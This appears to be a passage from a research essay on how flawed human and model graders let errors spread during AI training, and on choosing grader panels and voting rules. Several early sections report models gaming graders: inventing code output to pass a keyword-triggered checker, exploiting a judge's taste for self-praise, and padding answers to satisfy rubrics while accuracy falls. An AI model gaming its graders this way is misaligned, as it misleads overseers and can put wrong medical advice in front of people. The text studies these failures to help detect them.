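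In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced something like this with long sums of decimals. Their models started out right about 20% of the time. The checker passed every right answer, so wrong answers could never pass more often than right ones, but it also passed any answer containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that one model reached 85.6% accuracy with a checker without this flaw, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". The model mostly put "Certainly" in front of a proper calculation, but when the word was "python", it wrote something resembling code and made up the output. That passed every time, whereas a real calculation without the word passed only if the result was right.

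Models don't always learn to produce more of the wrong answers that a grader consistently accepts. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on programming tasks whose ordinary tests let some wrong programs through. Wrong programs made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Passing programs earned the same reward whether they were right or wrong, so selection couldn't favor either kind, as the toy model predicts for equal pass rates. The models already produced the same kinds of wrong output before training. Training on much stricter tests improved performance on new tasks by only 0.2 percentage points more than training on the ordinary tests, although 400 steps with small models may have been too little to reveal slower damage.

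The difference between these results probably depends on how many tasks the same error works on. The word "python" worked on every sum, while the wrong programs each exploited a gap in the tests for one task. An expert's false belief about one drug would help a model only on questions about that drug, but an expert's tendency to trust technical wording could help it on thousands of questions. Exploiting the second kind of weakness seems much more likely to spread.

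Rarity matters more in real training than in the toy model, where making blind-spot errors a thousand times rarer only delays their takeover by about 62 rounds. Real training can't reward an error that never appears among the sampled answers. A run with 300 steps and 512 answers per step produces 153,600 answers, so an error that occurs once in a million answers has about a 14% chance of appearing at all.

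Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how quickly a model learns to exploit a grader's bias. They gave a model judge one known bias at a time, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. In six of eight runs, the trained model began to exploit the bias after 68 to 478 steps. It never did in the other two, perhaps because the favoured behaviour was too rare. Models exploited a bias sooner when the favoured behaviour already tended to accompany good answers. On instruction-following tasks, the model began to exploit a preference for certain words after 116 steps and a preference for self-praise only after 478. Technical wording often accompanies good answers in medicine, so a model might learn early to exploit a grader's preference for it.

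Training can also spread traits that the reward doesn't target, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines this effect. If right answers about kidney drugs happen to cite more guidelines, selecting right answers could make citations more common in all answers, including wrong ones. Graders might then pass those wrong answers more often. The toy model leaves out this possibility because it keeps every pass rate fixed.

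The graders may change too. Experts who read hundreds of answers from one model might notice its habits and become harder to fool. But they usually don't learn which wrong answers they accepted, and the experiments with blood cells and ID cards suggest that people may miss a larger share of errors as errors become rare. Training that removes the plain errors could therefore make experts more likely to accept the rest. Automatic graders are easier to change. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), which repairs faulty rubrics before training, the method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at every step, so that the model never trains against the same rubric twice.

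### Training against rubrics

Much of the recent work replaces human graders with a model that applies a rubric. Even when experts write the criteria, the model may not apply them as the experts would. In Wang and colleagues' ProfBench study, the best model judge scored 78.2 out of 100 for agreement with the professionals, after a deduction for favouring particular models' reports. The study used the rubrics only for evaluation, so it doesn't show what a model would have learned from the judge's mistakes.

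In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed breakdown of errors during training. They trained models on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong model judge giving the reward, and had three stronger models check the results. In medicine, the share of the weak judge's newly credited criteria that the checkers unanimously rejected rose from 39% at the start of training to 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

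HealthBench scores for the medical model trained with the weak judge followed the same pattern as the toy model. They peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of the gain by step 450, while the judge's reward kept rising. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

Mahmoud and colleagues then sorted 53,447 criteria that the judge had wrongly credited, grouping them by the reason for the mistake. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, it merely implied or left out what the judge credited, and in 29% it contained a related but different claim or topic. These proportions hardly changed during training, although the number of mistakes grew. In the toy model, by contrast, blind-spot errors rise from 25% of accepted errors at the start to 98% after five rounds.

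This is evidence against a shift between error types, at least for these judges. But the categories describe how the judge misapplied a criterion, not how much medical knowledge it would take to catch the mistake. Plain errors could have given way to edge-of-competence errors within all three categories without changing the categories' proportions. The rubrics also came from a largely automated collection, and no human expert judged the answers during training.

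Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly can reward bad answers if the rubric omits something. After a model was trained with the strong judge in medicine, the three checkers using the rubric preferred its answers on 86% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and only 9% was for avoiding something or being accurate. HealthBench's physician-written criteria were less lopsided, at 76% and 23%.

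An answer with an error that no criterion mentions can score higher than a correct answer if the false sentence names an item on the rubric. So an expert's omission from a rubric can meet the toy model's condition even if the expert would have spotted the error immediately in the answer.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training a small model on medical rubrics raised its score for covering the listed points from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score on physician-written criteria not used in training from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case. A language model, not a clinician, graded the answers against both sets of criteria. The result suggests that physicians' criteria can reveal damage that other criteria miss, but it is not evidence that they would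 stay reliable if a developer trained a model against them.

The researchers could see part of the problem before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered the score by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Awarding points for a group of criteria only when all of them held, and adding rules for voiding a group, raised the final score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8 without reducing coverage, but this was still well below the untrained model's score.

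Some of the runs with planted biases did train on HealthBench's physician-written criteria, again with a model as the judge. Without a planted bias, training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the judge was biased toward self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. Training against expert criteria can help, but a biased judge can undo the benefit. The results for these runs don't break down medical errors by type.

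### An experiment that would test the shift

No experiment described here trained a model against human experts and counted which types of error became more common. The following design would do both, using questions about drugs.

1. Measure how often experts and novices accept right answers and each type of wrong answer, using the procedure for finding blind spots. Before training, write down which error types pass more often than right answers in each group.
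2. Have both groups grade the same few thousand answers from an untrained model. Train one reward model on the experts' verdicts and another on the novices'.
3. Train copies of the language model against each reward model, and further copies against a carefully checked answer key. Repeat each kind of training several times, because two runs with the same reward can turn out differently.
4. At regular intervals, collect answers to new questions. Specialists who took no part in the grading should use reference works to mark each answer right or wrong and record the type of error, without knowing which model wrote it.
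5. Ask new experts and novices to grade the same answers.

The main result would be the share of all answers that contain each type of error. If experts tend to miss a type of error and training exploits this, that type should become more common in the models trained on experts' verdicts, but not in those trained on novices' verdicts or the answer key. The fifth step shows whether real experts accept the errors. If they reject them, the fault lies in the reward model that was supposed to imitate the experts.

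The false acceptance rate can rise even when training goes well, because selection removes the errors that graders catch and leaves those that are harder to catch, so a higher rate would not be enough to show harm. With the invented novices, the rate rises from 34.5% to 50% after five rounds, while the share of answers that are wrong falls from half to about 2%. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the lack of improvement in correctness is therefore more worrying than the higher false acceptance rate alone.

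The specialists' workload would be manageable. In the first five rounds of the toy model, blind-spot errors rose from 2.5% to 8% of answers. To detect a rise of that size with 80% power, the specialists would need to label about 254 answers from each stage, though differences between training runs would increase that number. A cheaper pilot could skip the training, generate 64 answers to each question, and keep the answer each reward model scores highest. Zhang cites a study in which this kind of selection, without training, reproduced the inflated scores that a model judge had produced in training.

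Further runs could test whether experts adapt. Halfway through, the researchers would show the experts the wrong answers they had accepted, collect new verdicts and update the reward model. Without this step, 32% of answers in the toy model are wrong at round 20. If the step lowered the pass rate of blind-spot errors from 95% to 50% after round ten, that share would fall to less than 0.1%. A real model might start making a different error that the experts still accept, so the specialists would have to keep labelling answers after the update.

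## Choosing graders for a given set of answers

If the expert graders keep accepting an error, the developer can try to retrain them or change who does the grading. For a batch of answers about kidney drugs, it could hire a kidney specialist, a cardiologist, or someone with no medical training, or it could hire several people and combine their verdicts.

For answers about kidney drugs, a kidney specialist is the natural first choice, because knowledge of the subject exposes most errors. A cardiologist may charge as much and catch fewer errors, since kidney drugs are at the edge of a cardiologist's competence. A non-specialist is enough when the instructions already supply the knowledge needed, as with a narrow rubric criterion or a citation to look up. A panel makes sense when even the kidney specialist probably has a blind spot, but only if the other members don't share it.

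### Why more of the same expert does little

The usual argument for panels is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. But extra votes do harm when most voters are wrong, as happened with the students looking for rare blast cells, or when voters tend to miss the same things.

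Researchers call cases that most experts get wrong "wicked". *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed data from 102 radiologists who read mammograms and 13 clinicians who read spine X-rays, who all judged the same images again months later. The more the experts agreed on a case, the more confident they were and the less likely they were to change their minds, whether or not the majority was right. The evidence on wicked cases was clear for the mammograms but weaker for the spine X-rays, which included fewer of them. A developer therefore can't expect to find a mistake that most experts share by asking the same experts again.

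Shared mistakes also reduce what each extra grader adds. If k graders' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth roughly this many independent votes:

votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voting would have achieved.

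Panels of people did better in the same analysis, with ten people counting as four to six votes. But the answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people, which may make human panels look better than they are.

Human errors still overlap when the answer key is independent of the graders. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) simulated committees from individual cancer diagnoses. Individuals were right 67.8% of the time and majority votes 70.5%. If the errors had been independent, majority votes would have been right 75.6% of the time. AI help during the task nearly halved a measure of shared errors, and pooling the diagnoses then improved accuracy more than it had without AI help.

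### Adding a novice, and choosing the voting rule

The expert graders in the selection example passed 85% of right answers, 10% of plain errors and 95% of blind-spot errors. Suppose a novice also passes 85% of right answers, but 60% of plain errors and only 50% of blind-spot errors. This novice passes more plain errors than the novices in that example did. The table assumes that graders decide independently for a given type of answer. The last column uses the example's original mix of answers and assumes that the novice passes half of the edge-of-competence errors.

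| Panel and rule | Right answers passed | Plain errors passed | Blind-spot errors passed | Verdicts correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 85% | 10% | 95% | 83% |
| Three experts, all must accept | 61% | 0.1% | 86% | 78% |
| Two experts and a novice, all must accept | 61% | 0.6% | 45% | 79% |
| Three experts, majority | 94% | 3% | 99% | 91% |
| Two experts and a novice, majority | 94% | 12% | 95% | 87% |

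When every grader must accept an answer, replacing one expert with the novice nearly halves the blind-spot errors that pass (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.50 = 45%) and lets through almost no additional plain errors. Under majority voting, the same replacement is a poor choice because the two experts usually outvote the novice on blind-spot errors, and the novice's vote can complete a majority when one expert wrongly accepts a plain error.

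A developer who compared panels by overall accuracy would choose three experts and a majority vote, even though that combination passes the most blind-spot errors. These errors make up only 2.5% of the answers in this mix, so missing nearly all of them barely lowers overall accuracy.

In the selection example, blind-spot errors spread because one expert passed them 1.12 times as often as right answers. Requiring three experts to all accept an answer makes the problem worse, raising the ratio to 1.40, because each additional check rejects a larger share of right answers than of blind-spot errors. With two experts and a novice, the ratio is 0.73 if all must accept and 1.01 if a majority is enough, so blind-spot errors die out only if all three must accept.

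These results assume that the novice passes 50% of the blind-spot errors, which is an invented figure. With two experts and a unanimity rule, the ratio falls below 1 only if the third grader passes fewer than 68% of those errors. If confident technical wording persuades everyone, adding the novice doesn't help. The developer should use planted errors to measure the novice's pass rate before hiring a third grader.

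The assumption of independence matters too. If 95% of the blind-spot errors fool every expert and the other 5% fool none, three experts pass 95% of these errors instead of 86%, and the number of experts who must accept an answer no longer makes a difference. The mixed panel passes 47.5% instead of 45%, which slightly strengthens the case for mixing.

### Why a majority is often the wrong threshold

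Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, explain mathematically why a simple majority often fails. A group can wrongly say yes or wrongly say no, and making it larger reduces both errors only if the quorum, the share of yes votes it requires, is between the rate at which individuals wrongly say yes and the rate at which they rightly do. For graders, the quorum has to be above the rate at which they accept wrong answers and below the rate at which they accept right ones.

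With experts alone, no quorum can meet this condition for blind-spot errors, because experts accept 95% of those errors and only 85% of right answers. In a panel of half experts and half novices, members accept an average of 72.5% of blind-spot errors, so a quorum of 80% would work but a majority would not. With five experts and five novices, requiring eight acceptances passes 82% of right answers and 43% of blind-spot errors, while requiring six passes 93% of blind-spot errors. Requiring eight rejects far fewer right answers than the three-person unanimous panel does, but it needs ten people.

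Counting votes also ignores how confident each grader was. A 2017 article from UC Santa Barbara on visual search points out that a majority vote fails when only a few observers happen to look at the target, while averaging everyone's responses can work if those few are very confident. Averaging might also help when one grader spots an error that everyone else overlooks. It would not help if a blind spot makes the experts confident too, and in that case a written reason is more useful than a confidence rating. If one novice writes "the label for this drug gives a different dose", that should be enough to hold back an answer that two experts have passed, at least until somebody reads the label.

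### Evidence on pooled judgements

Pooling works well when the graders are about equally good and make different mistakes. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) combined independent readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists. Single radiologists caught 76% of cancers and wrongly recalled 34% of healthy women. Groups of five with a suitable quorum could catch 86% of cancers with about the same share of false alarms, or cut false alarms to 23% while catching about as many cancers as single radiologists. The groups also beat their best member, and the gains levelled off at around nine readers.

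A 2016 study led by Ralf Kurvers tested when a group of doctors makes better diagnoses than its best member. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, the study used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors, combined either by majority vote or by taking the most confident doctor's opinion. Groups beat their best member only when the doctors were similarly accurate, and relying on the best doctor alone was better when accuracy differed too much.

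The invented graders behave the same way. The expert is right about 83% of the time and the novice about 64%. A majority vote of one expert and two novices is right only 75% of the time, so the developer would do better to use the expert alone. But Kurvers's result is about overall accuracy, so it doesn't rule out adding a weaker grader to catch one type of error, provided that the rule lets that person block an answer and the developer can accept losing some right answers.

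*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) compared specialists with pooled non-specialists on 166 online teaching cases. Specialists working alone in their own speciality included a correct diagnosis among their top three 66.3% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the pooled lists of two non-specialists and 85.5% for those of nine. This is a weaker case for non-specialists than it first seems, because individual non-specialists were almost as accurate as the specialists, at 63.9%, and Kurvers found that pooling needs similar abilities.

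The doctors were also proposing diagnoses, not judging someone else's. When people can write any diagnosis, the correct ones tend to match and the wrong ones tend to differ, so pooling separates them. When graders can only say right or wrong, everyone who misjudges an answer gives the same verdict. The result therefore gives little reason to expect that nine general practitioners would catch an error that a cardiologist misses.

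Specialists in neighbouring fields may be a good compromise, since they know enough to reject plain errors and have learned the subject differently. Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues found in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (2018) that pooling the readings of chiropractors, chiropractic radiologists and medical radiologists improved accuracy. But all three groups read spine images professionally, so their expertise overlapped more than a cardiologist's and a kidney specialist's would.

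Researchers have not yet settled which mix of graders a panel should have for AI answers. Kohli leaves open whether graders would make more independent errors on panels that combine people and models. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) simulates every mix from three human reviewers to three AI reviewers on 53 scientific papers. The same design would suit panels of experts and novices grading AI answers. Researchers would plant errors in the answers, sort them by type, and score each panel under several voting rules.

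*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that crowdworkers' ratings agreed poorly with experts' and were higher on 18 of 21 components of empathy. Lenient novices would do the most damage if such a panel decided by majority vote. But poor agreement with experts is not enough to disqualify a grader, because a novice who catches mistakes the experts share will also disagree with them.

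### Sending answers to graders by tested knowledge

Job titles are a convenient but often poor way to match graders to answers. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked 123 professionals at six workshops on subjects such as public health and frog biology to rate one another's expertise, then to estimate facts from their field. People with more years of experience generally got higher ratings from their peers, and self-ratings closely matched peer ratings. But none of the correlations between peer ratings and accuracy was statistically significant. Each workshop used only five to ten questions, too few to measure one person's accuracy well, so the true relationship could be somewhat stronger.

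Other studies mostly agree. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, the titles, affiliations and ages of 76 experts made no clear difference to their accuracy, although those who had published were better calibrated. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* (2025) found that self-confidence and a relevant formal qualification predicted accuracy, but work experience did not. A qualification in the exact skill needed may therefore be a better reason to choose a grader than long experience in a related area.

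Graders' descriptions of their own expertise can fail to predict their accuracy. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for crowdworkers who didn't and 80.8% for students recruited locally. The paper suggests that the crowdworkers may not have understood that "English language" expertise meant linguistics.

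It is better to assign answers to graders based on what they have shown they can do. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes recruiting several professional annotation teams and selecting those that scored above 90% on a pilot set. This filter is sensible, but if 2.5% of the pilot answers contained blind-spot errors, a team could wrongly accept all of them and still score 97.5%. A qualification test also doesn't guarantee good work afterwards. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), the researchers checked 108 annotations by crowdworkers and judged only 45% correct, even though the workers had completed a qualification task.

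Routing also requires knowing the expertise needed to grade each answer. *MERIT* (2026), which concerns assigning reviewers to scientific papers, lists the core expertise needed to judge a paper's main contribution separately from secondary expertise that would help. For an answer about the dose of a blood thinner in a patient with failing kidneys, the core expertise is how kidney function changes the dose, and knowledge of heart rhythm is secondary. Assigning graders by the drug's name might send the answer to a cardiologist.

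Different people can grade different aspects of the same answer. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a project on grading Russian-language model answers, tested its annotators before hiring them and gave criteria such as attractive formatting to a crowd and language errors to a panel of editors. This split also keeps the specialist's verdict on the facts separate from anyone's opinion of the style.

To assign graders by tested knowledge, a developer could test every candidate on answers with planted errors in each topic, then give each topic to the candidate who best tells flawed answers from sound ones. The developer should ignore small differences. If one grader catches 16 of 20 planted errors about kidney drugs and another catches 13, the gap is about 1.1 standard errors, and the cheaper grader may be just as good.

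### What a panel costs

A panel that must approve an answer unanimously can stop at the first rejection, so the cheapest grader should usually go first. Suppose an expert's verdict costs $50 and a novice's costs $10. With the same mix of answers as before, the novice passes 71.5% of them on to the expert, so the pair costs about $46 per answer, less than the expert alone. If the expert goes first, the verdicts are the same but the cost rises to $55.

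| Graders, all of whom must accept | Cost per answer graded | Cost per right answer kept | Blind-spot errors passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | $50 | $118 | 95% |
| Novice, then expert | $46 | $127 | 48% |
| Three experts in turn | $96 | $312 | 86% |

Adding the novice raises the cost of each right answer kept by about 8% and halves the blind-spot errors. Using three experts costs far more and removes few of those errors. The developer should mix some answers the novice rejected into the expert's set, so that the expert doesn't assume an answer is probably right because the novice passed it.

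Accepting only the answers that every grader approves works for a developer who is collecting good examples for training and can discard some of them. It is a bad rule for measuring how often a model is right, because requiring both the novice and the expert to approve rejects 28% of the right answers. An evaluation therefore has to settle disagreements between graders.

Wolf and colleagues suggest saving specialists' time by starting with two readers and adding more only if they disagree. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI-written medical notes, uses a version of this with models. Two reviewers from different model families try to refute each suspected error, and a third decides if they disagree. This gives the same results as a majority vote of three but usually needs only two reviews.

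It also has the weakness of a majority vote. Two experts from the example would both accept 90% of blind-spot errors, and nobody would check those answers again. An expert and a novice would both accept only 48%, but they would disagree about 41% of all answers, compared with 24% for two experts. If another expert then settled every disagreement by opinion, 95% of the blind-spot errors would still pass. The extra disagreements are worth the added work only if the person settling them looks up the disputed fact.
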